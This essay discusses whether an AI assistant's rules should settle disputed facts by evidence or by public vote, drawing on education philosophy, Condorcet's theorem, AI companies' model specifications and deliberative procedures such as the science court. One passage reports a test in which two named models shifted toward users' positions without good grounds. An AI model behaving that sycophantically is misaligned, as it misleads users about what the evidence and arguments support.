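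Both camps were estimating a probability, so their disagreement was factual, even though months of discussion hardly reduced it and they didn't expect the next few years of evidence to help much. A disagreement that remains after people have shared their information may still be factual. For example, people may still disagree about whether the vaccine warning would reduce vaccination, because nobody has tested this in a trial. To find out whether a trial is worth running, organizers could ask supporters and opponents what they expect it to show and how they would vote after each result.

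### Why a correction may leave a vote unchanged

One explanation is that people didn't believe the correction. In that case, the vote doesn't show what they would want if they had accurate beliefs. This can't explain most of the results above, because participants usually updated their beliefs. Disbelief could be more common in a consultation run by an AI company that some voters distrust.

Another is that people had several reasons, each enough on its own for the same vote, like the voters in the four-group example who are both alarmed and cautious. The reason that remains after a correction may be another mistaken belief rather than a value. A parent who stops believing that a vaccine causes autism may still wrongly believe that it causes diabetes. Correcting only one of these beliefs would not change the parent's vote, but correcting both might. Organizers should give people all the main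 facts together before concluding that information makes no difference.

The belief may also have been a *rationalization*, a reason adopted to justify an existing attitude. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this could explain their results. People may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it fits their dislike. If so, correcting the estimate removes the justification but leaves the dislike. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, also found only a small effect when they corrected Americans' beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. They attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people who lose one argument move to another.

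The experiments by Grigorieff and colleagues are evidence that this explanation does not apply to everyone. Correcting Republicans' beliefs about immigrants affected their policy views, which should not have happened if those beliefs were only rationalizations.

Organizers can investigate these explanations by asking voters for all their reasons before the correction, and for both their estimate and their reasons afterward.

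| Explanation | Estimate after the correction | Reasons after the correction | What organizers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not believed | Little change | The same as before | Use a fixed-fact question, and ask which source the voter would trust |
| Several sufficient reasons | Closer to the evidence | Another reason the voter had already given | Check whether that reason is a value or another factual belief |
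| Rationalization | Closer to the evidence | A new reason | Ask whether the voter would change sides if the new reason were false too |

These signs aren't conclusive. People may report an official figure without believing it, as with any belief question. Someone who gives a new reason may have held it all along and not thought it worth mentioning. If a voter says that no fact would change their vote, organizers can reasonably treat the vote as a value judgment when setting a rule, whatever psychological process led to it.

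A consultation also needs enough people to detect a change. If 1,000 people take part and a random half receive the facts, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 percentage points when support is close to 50 percent. An effect as large as the 5 points in the French study could easily go unnoticed. Asking the same people to vote before and after they read the facts usually gives a more precise estimate, although some will stick to their first vote to appear consistent. To check whether the first vote affects the second, organizers could have half of the sample vote twice and the other half vote only after reading the facts. If the two halves vote differently after reading, the first vote probably had an effect.

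## Should a factual split be settled by evidence or shown as viewpoints?

Once organizers know that a vote rests partly on mistaken beliefs, the developer has to decide how the assistant should treat those beliefs. In the four-group example, 60 percent of voters supported the vaccine warning, but only 30 percent would have if everyone had known the true rate of harm. The developer could use the evidence to settle the rate and have the assistant give parents the correct figure, or it could have the assistant present a 2 percent risk and a 40 percent risk as two viewpoints held by members of the public.

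Teachers face a similar choice whenever a lesson includes a topic the public disagrees about, and philosophers of education have argued about that choice for decades.

### Questions that evidence has closed

R. F. Dearden, a British philosopher of education, proposed in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981) that a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. This test is known as the *epistemic criterion*, and Michael Hand defended it in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). It implies that teachers should present a question as open only when the evidence and arguments leave it open. The shape of the Earth would be a closed question even if half the class believed it was flat, while the identity of Jack the Ripper would remain open even if every student suspected the same man.

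Hand argues that schools should teach students to think rationally, which includes believing things only as firmly as the evidence warrants. A teacher who presents a settled question as open gives them practice in doubting what the evidence has settled. The argument also applies to an assistant, because a parent who reads one paragraph defending a 2 percent risk and another defending 40 percent could reasonably conclude that researchers don't know which is right.

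Presenting both sides can mislead people about how much experts agree, even when they have the numbers in front of them. Psychologist Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) tested this. Everyone in the main comparison saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side, as in a typical news report. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less. They were also worse at telling issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which the panel was divided. When the experts did largely agree, those who had read the comments were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

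This is a problem for Overton responses, because false balance may persist even if the assistant makes the case for each view and then adds that nearly all researchers hold the first one. Koehler's participants had that kind of information, and the pair of comments still distorted their impression. But he measured what people thought about the experts, which may differ from what they would believe about a vaccine or do about it.

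The usual objection to the epistemic criterion is that experts are sometimes wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most of them to a bacterium. An assistant that followed the criterion in 1975 would have given patients the wrong explanation. But a survey of public opinion wouldn't have helped those patients, because hardly anyone outside medicine suspected a bacterium either. An assistant would have served them better by telling them how strong the evidence was and changing its answer when the evidence changed.

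Evidence also doesn't have to be complete to settle a vote. Researchers could rule out a 40 percent rate of harm while still disagreeing about whether the true rate was 2 or 5 percent. That would be enough in the four-group example, because no voter's threshold lies between 2 and 5 percent.

### When the public is still arguing

In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study how American schools teach politics, argue instead that teachers have a reason to present an issue as open if it is part of public debate, appearing on ballots, in courts, in legislatures and in party platforms. They say students will have to make decisions with people who disagree with them, so they need practice in understanding those people's reasons.

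An assistant that gives only the official injury rate does little to help a parent understand why the neighbors refuse the vaccine. A parent who distrusts officials may also take the figure as a sign that the assistant speaks for those officials, and look for another source. Declining to answer has similar drawbacks, since according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo.

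Hess and McAvoy mainly have in mind questions about what the government should do, and they don't ask teachers to reopen a settled question of fact just because politicians dispute it. This limit makes sense because interested parties can manufacture a controversy. In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best way to compete with what the public knew about smoking. If public argument were enough to make a question open, tobacco companies could have gotten balanced treatment just by continuing to argue.

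Researchers who collect disputed facts have the same difficulty. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a set of questions for testing language models, defines disputable facts as facts that differ depending on the viewpoint. It draws them from controversial Wikipedia articles, using places where one edit replaced a word and the next edit restored it. It excludes pairs of edits that involved an anonymous user, to screen out vandalism, and changes that only rephrased the text. The paper assumes that each side of a controversy has sufficient evidence, but two editors can keep undoing each other's work even if one of them has none.

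An assistant can take account of a controversy by reporting that people disagree, without treating the sides as equally well supported. It could give a parent the rate that the studies found, say that many others believe the risk is much higher, and explain where that belief comes from. The controversy then affects which worries the answer addresses and how much it explains, but not the rate it gives.

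### Being right and being in charge

Even if the experts are right about the vaccine, it doesn't follow that they should decide how an assistant behaves. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers anyone who claims power on the basis of superior knowledge with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people probably know better than others, but he argues that people could reasonably object to any particular list of the wiser people. For example, educated people might share a bias that does more harm than their education does good.

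This objection applies to a developer who acts on the evidence-adjusted split, because the developer would be replacing an actual vote with an estimate. In the 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, but not to treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Similarly, voters who would oppose the warning if they knew the facts haven't yet voted against it. The simplest remedy is to show them the evidence and let them vote again.

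The objection is much weaker against an assistant that tells a parent the injury rate, because the parent is free to disbelieve it. Presenting several rates as viewpoints would still leave experts and developers with influence, since someone at the company would have to choose which viewpoints to include. A company that answers factual questions for much of the public does have a kind of power, and could change how people vote without overruling them. That is a good reason to let outsiders check how the company judges evidence, but it is no reason to present a false rate as a serious possibility.

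Estlund's argument therefore supports letting evidence determine what the assistant tells parents about the vaccine. It also supports giving the public, once it has seen that evidence, a strong claim to decide whether the warning comes first.

### Counting votes as evidence

A vote can be evidence about a fact. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem showing that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members.

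Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three voters has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right one. All three will be right 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of the time, and exactly two will be right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority will be right 64.8 percent of the time. The group does better than any one voter because two correct voters can outvote one who is wrong. This advantage grows with the number of voters, even if each is barely better than a coin toss.

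| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

With 1,001 voters, about the size of many public consultations, a two-percentage-point difference in how often each person is right can separate a fairly reliable majority from a misleading one. A larger sample makes the majority more reliable only if each person is right more than half the time. Below that, it makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

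Condorcet's theorem could apply to a vote on a belief question, such as whether the vaccine seriously injures more than one child in ten. It doesn't apply to the vote on the warning, because supporters and opponents may agree about the rate and want different things. Most voters in the four-group example would answer the belief question correctly, since 60 percent of them are informed. But in the population that divided only by beliefs, 60 percent believed the rate was 0.4, so most would be wrong. Organizers can't tell which population they have without looking at the evidence, and after that they no longer need the vote to learn the rate.

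The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 1,001 people get all their information about the vaccine from five news outlets, with about 200 relying on each. Each outlet is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Most of the voters will be right whenever at least three outlets are, which is about 68 percent of the time. If each person had looked into the question separately, with the same 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would almost never be wrong. Adding a million more readers would make no difference, because there would still be only five independent opinions.

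People often make the same mistakes. Many Americans, for example, overestimate the number of immigrants in their country. Experts can share mistakes too. If a hundred scientists all rely on one flawed dataset, their agreement is little better evidence than one scientist's opinion. It is much stronger evidence if they used different data and methods.

Votes are better evidence on questions where each voter has independent knowledge. For example, parents have some idea of how they would react to a warning at the top of an answer, and no study of side effects can show that. A trial would be more reliable, because people often mispredict their own behavior, but until someone runs one, asking a thousand parents may be the best way to find out.

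### Facts with more than one recognized authority

Settling a factual split by evidence is harder when people disagree about whose records count. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, argue that some factual questions have several legitimate answers, depending on which sources and authorities a person recognizes. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and tested whether four language models would acknowledge the disputes. None did reliably, and having them reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

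Many of the clearest cases concern territory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate the size of language models, describes an audit of 557 questions based on Wikidata. Two were about Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, where Wikidata gives one answer but a reasonable model might give another. Russia took control of Crimea in 2014, but most governments regard it as part of Ukraine. Several countries claim the Spratlys.

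An assistant that named one country as the owner of Cape Plaka would be taking a side. Much of the dispute disappears if the answer instead says who controls the cape and which governments recognize that control, because supporters of either country could accept both statements. They would still disagree about whether the annexation was legitimate, which is a question of law and values.

The same audit shows why a developer shouldn't assume that conflicting records always reflect rival authorities. In some cases, Wikidata was wrong. It still placed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019, and it credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to a bronze foundry instead of the artist, Alberto Giacometti. Other questions were too vague to answer, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which doesn't specify which Putnam. An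 assistant that presented every conflict between sources as a difference of viewpoint would wrongly present Roku's old address as a matter of dispute, like the status of Crimea.

Medical authorities can also appear to disagree about a fact when they disagree about something else. In April 2021, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine outweighed the risk of a rare clotting disorder. A week later, Denmark stopped using the vaccine. Both thought the vaccine could probably cause the disorder, but Denmark had its epidemic under control and had other vaccines available, so it had less to gain from taking the risk. An assistant that only told people "regulators disagree about whether this vaccine is safe" would have left out most of what they agreed on.

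### Reasoning about values

Settling facts by evidence and values by votes may exaggerate the difference between them. Putnam thought that people can reason about values, and Hand applies the epistemic criterion to moral questions as well as factual ones. In later work, Hand argues that some moral standards, such as the bans on killing and stealing, are so well justified that schools should teach them as settled.

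OpenAI also treats some moral questions as settled. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the October 2025 Model Spec has the assistant describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if the user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly say that these are wrong. This difference in treatment is hard to justify if values are only preferences. Slavery was wrong even when many people supported it, so its wrongness doesn't depend on how many people oppose it in a survey.

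If some moral positions have better reasons behind them than others, a model should be able to respond to those reasons. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes a way to measure whether it does. A model that changes its position during a conversation should do so because the user has offered new evidence, a new argument or a value it had overlooked, not because the user is annoyed or keeps repeating a claim. In a small test on disputed value questions, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move toward the user's view without good grounds. The paper acknowledges that someone has to decide which grounds count as good, and that people will disagree about this too.

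Two researchers who dispute the vaccine's injury rate can still each specify what result would prove them wrong, and a third can run the study, but nobody can run an equivalent study of how much weight a parent's right to know deserves.

This also makes agreement among experts less persuasive in ethics than in medicine. In a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about four in five considered first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. Few opponents of abortion would take this as proof that they are mistaken. They could object, on grounds Condorcet would recognize, that the philosophers may share the outlook of the universities where they work and have no measurement that could expose a shared error.

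A developer can therefore give evidence more weight in settling factual questions than it gives expert opinion in settling value questions, and still have the assistant reason about both. If a user wants an answer to begin with the vaccine warning because parents have a right to know the risks, the assistant could ask whether that right also covers the risks of the disease. The user might then decide that the answer should begin with both sets of risks, and would have changed their mind about values for a good reason.

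### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to the epistemic criterion on questions of fact. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. It should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. It may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user. It also shouldn't change the facts in an answer because the user has expressed an opinion.

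But under the same version, the assistant should divide its attention among perspectives according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support", and the two can conflict. In the four-group example, the evidence supports the 2 percent rate, but only 60 percent of voters accept it. OpenAI doesn't explain how to combine the two. If they counted equally and all the evidence supported the 2 percent rate, that rate would get 80 percent of the attention and the false one 20 percent. The division also depends on whose acceptance counts, because nearly all medical researchers might accept a rate that much of the public rejects.

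The rule for factual questions should prevent this if a parent asks only for the injury rate. It is less clear what the assistant should do if the parent asks whether the vaccine is safe, which is a mixed claim. One of OpenAI's model answers, on whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, illustrates the problem. It says that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, and that opponents expect them to discourage investment and drive wealth abroad. Economists have studied these effects, but the answer doesn't mention how large they are or how strong the evidence is. Because fairness is partly a matter of values, the answer presents the factual predictions as viewpoints too.

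OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. A parent who asks how to treat the injuries that "four in ten" vaccinated children suffer is relying on such a premise. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized its rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He also complains that in many of the new examples, several rules would each lead to the same answer on their own, so the examples don't show what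 the model should do in difficult cases. An example in which most of the public believes something that the evidence contradicts would be useful.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ask the company's model, Claude, to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This applies the same test to facts and values, which fits Hand's view that some moral questions are settled too. But the result depends on whose consensus counts. Claude would treat the injury rate in the four-group example as settled if it looked for consensus among researchers, but as open if it looked among voters. For moral questions, using specialists' consensus would mean relying on people like the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, while using the public's would leave few contested questions settled.

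Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgment in Claude to giving it strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation. They acknowledge that this makes Claude's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. This matters for a public consultation because people can vote on a rule such as "give the injury rate that the best studies support, even if many people doubt it", and later check whether Claude follows it. It would be much harder for them to check whether Claude had correctly judged that a consensus existed.

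### US rules for federal purchases

Governments can also set such rules as customers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. It sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies to include both principles in their contracts.

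The truth-seeking principle is close to the epistemic criterion, because it allows for uncertainty when reliable information is lacking or in conflict and doesn't mention public disagreement. The neutrality principle can conflict with it. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, as an example of an ideological dogma. How much either affects hiring is partly a factual question. A truth-seeking model should report what studies have found, whichever side it helps, but a company that wants government contracts may find it safer to have the model avoid the subject. A left-wing government could cause the same problem by classifying doubts about whether diversity programs work as prejudice.

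The order also criticizes a model for advising a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes nearly the same question, and the approved answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable. The outcome is given in the question, so the facts are not in dispute. The White House and OpenAI both treat it as a question about values with one right answer.

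## Who judges what the evidence shows

For evidence to settle the factual part of a vote, someone has to decide what it shows. Researchers have tried several procedures in which the public or its representatives judge the values and someone else judges the facts. One of the earliest settled a dispute about police bullets.

### Choosing bullets for the Denver police

In 1974, the Denver police department decided to replace the round-nosed bullets in its handguns because it thought they too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. He claimed that they would stop people more reliably and be less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for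 support.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman intervened in a dispute over which bullet to buy, and published their study in 1976. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that people had confused what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet would do. Policy makers were judging ballistics without the expertise to do so, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

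Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs:

1. They found out what mattered to the policy makers. There were three aims: stopping the person, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders.
2. They had ballistics experts rate each bullet on each aim.
3. They gave the three aims equal weight and combined the weights with the experts' ratings into one score per bullet.

An invented example shows how the formula works. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

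| Bullet | Stopping the person | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-nosed | 30 | 50 | 45 | 41.7 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 20 | 25 | 41.7 |
| Third bullet | 60 | 55 | 60 | 58.3 |

The first two bullets tie, so an argument about only those two might never be settled. The third beats the round-nosed bullet on every aim, so nobody who accepts the ratings has a reason to prefer the round-nosed one. If the other aims are weighted equally, someone would prefer the hollow-point to the third bullet only if they gave stopping the person more than about 64 percent of the total weight.

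Similarly, in Denver, Hammond and Adelman identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it. Because it was better on all three aims, the choice between it and the old bullet didn't depend on how much weight each aim was given. Most disputes probably don't have an option like this, but people won't find one while they are arguing about only two options.

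Equal weights in effect gave safety two-thirds of the weight and stopping the person one-third, because the experts' ratings of the bullets for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Organizers who use this method should check for overlapping aims and try other weights to see whether the winner changes.

The organizers also need a way to find out people's weights, since many people can't state them. Hammond had worked on this problem since the 1950s. In one study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a formula to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients, which showed how much weight the clinician gave to each feature of the responses. He then used the formulas to predict the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 patients, and the median correlation between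 predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. In a consultation, each participant could rate a few dozen invented cases that combine different injury rates, disease risks and effects on parents, and the organizers could work out the participant's weights from the ratings.

For the vaccine vote, the Denver method would start by adding options. The assistant could lead with the warning, end with it, or open with the risks of both the vaccine and the disease. Researchers could then measure how many parents vaccinate after each version and how many can correctly state the risks. Voters would decide how much each result matters.

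### The science court

In other disputes, the experts contradict one another. In the 1970s, hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and hundreds of others signed one in favor. In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed an institution to deal with such disputes, and journalists named it the "science court". The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently made a similar proposal and joined the effort, tells its history in *The Science Court* (1993).

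In the court, scientists on each side of a controversy would list the facts they considered relevant, and a referee would set aside those that both sides accepted. The two sides would then argue about the rest and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who would be competent scientists but not specialists in the disputed field. The judges would report which claims were wrong, which the evidence left open, and whether more research could settle them. They could decide whether a certain dose of radiation might cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether the electricity was worth that many cancers.

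A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out the details, and about 250 people attended a meeting on the idea in 1976. By January 1977, the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. But Jimmy Carter became president that month, his staff had other priorities, and the full trial never took place.

Critics had two main objections. The first was that a "supreme court" of science would officially back one side of an open question. The name added to this concern, and Mazur writes that it reminded people of the authorities who condemned Galileo. The second objection was that nobody can separate scientific questions from political ones.

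Mazur tested the second objection on high-voltage power lines, which some scientists in New York State considered a health hazard. The opposing experts had testified at the same hearings for three years but had never compared their positions directly. Two scientists who believed in the danger sent Mazur a list of factual claims. When their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable, the two revised the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at universities on the chemical leak at Love Canal and on missile defense. Mazur reports that separating the facts from the policy was never a serious problem, and that the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected.

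The few claims still in dispute at the end could not be settled, usually because nobody had the data. Mazur therefore concluded that the court didn't need judges. A referee could help the two sides write separate lists of the facts they agreed on and the claims they disputed. This would also answer the first objection, since nobody would issue a verdict.

Mazur had helped design the court and refereed the power line trial himself. The trials took place at universities, and no decision depended on them. His case for dropping the judges also depends on the disputes he studied. In some disputes, the data exist and one side rejects them. If a referee simply recorded "the vaccine seriously injures 40 percent of children" as a disputed claim, readers could think the evidence was evenly balanced. The list should therefore include the studies behind each claim, and somebody still has to assess them.

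Mazur also noticed that in every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. An AI company could have the same problem, because people who like what its assistant already tells users have little to gain from a hearing.

### Three groups with three jobs

In the science court, the public took no part until the scientists had finished. *Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure that gives the public a larger role and divides the work among three groups.

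In Renn and colleagues' procedure, interest groups such as businesses, unions and environmental organizations first list everything they think matters in the decision. The organizers then combine the lists. A group can give an item it considers irrelevant a weight of zero but can't delete it. Renn and colleagues don't let these groups rate the options or set the final weights, because they expect the groups to choose numbers that favor the option they already want.

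Teams of three or four experts then estimate how each option would perform on each item. The teams whose estimates are furthest from the median have to defend them in front of everyone. The organizers then mix the teams and repeat the exercise until the estimates stop changing. Experts who were only missing information can catch up, and any remaining disagreement goes into the results as a range, along with the reasons for it.

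Finally, randomly chosen citizens spend several days studying the options and questioning experts and interest groups. They weight the items and recommend a policy. The organizers calculate a score for each option from these weights, but unlike in Denver, the score doesn't decide anything. If the score conflicts with a participant's preference, the participant is asked to think about why, and may have a reason the list left out.

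In 1982, the West German government paid for a large test of this procedure on four options for the country's energy supply. Thirteen interest groups produced 141 criteria, and about 30 experts estimated how the options would perform on them. Then 24 panels of about 25 citizens each met for four days. All 24 rejected the option with the highest energy supply and preferred saving energy. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for the time being, and wanted stricter environmental rules for fossil fuels even if energy became more expensive.

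Only 20 percent of the people invited took part, and hardly any of the participants were self-employed. Some reviewers doubted that untrained citizens could understand the data, or objected that the panels were not accountable to anyone. The panels' recommendations were only advisory, which Renn and colleagues thought was right because the panelists would not have to carry them out.

A smaller test in New Jersey went less smoothly. The state wanted citizens to help write the rules for spreading sewage sludge on a university's research farm. Nine experts rated the risks and assumed that the neighbors would worry about odor, traffic and groundwater. The neighbors worried more that their farming community would become known as a waste dump and that pollutants would build up in the soil over many years. They also objected that they had not been given the option of rejecting the project. They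 sent the organizers away, held their own meetings and rejected the project, and the university withdrew it.

Renn and colleagues concluded that participants should help plan the procedure. They also advised against citizen panels for yes-or-no decisions, because people tend to take the easy option and reject anything new. The vote on the vaccine warning is a yes-or-no decision, which is another reason to offer voters several versions of the answer.

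### Which facts to study

Meanwhile, the United States had built a similar division into its rules for dangerous chemicals and other hazards. In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended separating *risk assessment* from *risk management* to protect the science from political pressure. Scientists would estimate how many people a hazard would harm, and officials would decide what to do about it.

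Thirteen years later, the council changed its advice. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the first chapter of its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*, criticizes the usual practice of treating a description of a risk as a summary that scientists write after finishing their work. The council now wanted the people affected to take part from the beginning, because scientists who work alone can study the wrong question, even if they study it carefully.

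The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, spent $6 million reassessing the dangers of the pollutant dioxin, trying to summarize research that had cost about $1 billion. Much of the effort went into estimating how strongly dioxin causes cancer. But officials needed the answer for decisions such as where to build waste incinerators, which release many other chemicals too. The neighbors of a proposed incinerator might care more about why their town, which already had several toxic sites, should get another, and even a perfect estimate of the cancer risk wouldn't answer that question.

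In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a new incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy grew. Some residents feared that by the time the results came in, the owners would have spent so much on the plant that the government couldn't refuse to let it open, and more emissions data did not address that fear.

Under the 1996 report's approach, residents have a say in which facts scientists look for, but they don't vote on how toxic dioxin is. In the vaccine vote, parents may want to know how quickly doctors can treat an injury, who pays for the treatment, or whether anyone would notice a problem that appeared years later. Researchers might miss these questions if they assume that parents care only about the injury rate. If organizers ask parents what they want to know before preparing the background material, they can have experts answer those questions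 too.

### Public rules for vaccine information

The process Konya and colleagues tested follows much of this advice. Experts revised the vaccine rules the public had proposed, and the public had the final vote. The rules won 78 percent support overall and at least 72 percent among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Those voters agreed on rules for how the assistant should handle the topic, even though they did not agree about vaccines. Some of the rules specify who should judge the facts. One clause has the assistant follow medical journals when they contradict information from a pharmaceutical company. People who think the companies hide injuries can support this, and so can people who think the vaccines are very safe and trust the journals to confirm it.

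The software that helped write the rules also measured agreement rather than accuracy. It found the popular answer that best supported each draft clause and scored how strongly the answer implied the clause. It then multiplied that score by the share of people who agreed with the answer in the group that agreed least. One draft clause required the assistant to link to reputable medical sources. Its supporting answer implied it fairly strongly (0.8) and had 60 percent agreement in the group that agreed least, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The organizers then picked 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 or 40 the software usually produced.

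The experts supplied knowledge that the voters lacked. In the run on medical advice, a draft clause referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor pointed out that medicine has a rough ranking of sources, and the organizers added that ranking as a clause. Guidelines from medical societies come first, then analyses that combine many studies, then single randomized trials, then observational studies, and finally the opinions of individual doctors. The public could then accept or reject the ranking.

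The public had much less control over who the experts were. The organizers recruited them through personal contacts. The experts included doctors, medical researchers, AI policy specialists and people from earlier vaccine discussions between Democrats and Republicans. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased organizers could damage the process, since the organizers also choose the background material and decide which edits to accept. An AI company could reduce this problem by letting public health officials and vaccine critics each nominate some of the experts, and by publishing every change the experts made.

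The 78 percent may also be somewhat high. People who were excited about AI were more likely to support the guidelines, and the samples overrepresented them. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support for the medical advice guidelines, which the most skewed sample voted on, could be up to 10 percent lower.

### Betting on what a rule would do

Experts on vaccines may know little about how parents react to a chatbot. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving such predictions to a betting market, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In his system, which he calls *futarchy*, voters or their representatives choose a measure of success. Traders then bet on how high it would be with and without a proposed policy, and the government adopts the policy if market prices indicate that it would raise the measure.

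For the vaccine vote, the public might choose to count serious injuries from either the vaccine or the disease. Suppose traders expect 120 injuries per million children if the warning comes first and 100 if it comes last. By that measure, the warning should come last. But some voters also want parents to know the risks, and traders may expect 70 percent of parents to know them with an early warning and 50 percent with a late one. Moving the warning from last to first would then mean 20 more injuries per million children and raise the share of informed parents by 20 percentage points. The choice depends on whether one more percentage point of informed parents is worth one more injury per million children, which a market can't determine.

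The two estimates come from two sets of bets. If the company puts the warning last, it cancels every bet on what would happen with the warning first and returns the money. These bets can make the warning look more harmful than it is. Traders know the company might put the warning first only after bad news about the vaccine, so they may expect few vaccinations in that case because of the news. The company could avoid this by promising to show the two versions to randomly chosen users, but that would be a trial, which gives better evidence than a forecast. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which of several hundred proposed rules to test in a trial.

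Organizers can also ask for forecasts without a market and score them. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If such events happen eight times out of ten, that person averages 0.16, while someone who always answers "50 percent" averages 0.25. Doctors, parents and AI systems can all be scored this way, so people who distrust credentials can look at forecasting records instead.

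Scoring forecasts requires someone to announce the right answer. This is easy when the forecast is about how many parents vaccinate after reading a warning, but much harder when it is about whether a vaccine causes a certain illness. If a health agency announces the answer, forecasters earn points for predicting what the agency will publish, even if they think the agency is wrong.

### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

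The social network X leaves a similar judgment to its users. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that correct or add to a post, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The software predicts each rating from how generous the rater usually is, how helpful the note is, and how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint, which it infers from the person's past ratings. It shows a note to everyone only if the note's helpfulness is high after the effect of viewpoint is removed.

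Suppose 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note is helpful according to 90 percent of the left-leaning raters but only 10 percent of the right-leaning ones. The second is helpful according to 65 percent of each group. A simple count favors the first note, 74 percent to 65 percent. If the two groups are equally far from the middle, the software would estimate that a person in the middle has about a 50 percent chance of finding the first note helpful and a 65 percent chance of finding the second helpful, so the second does better.

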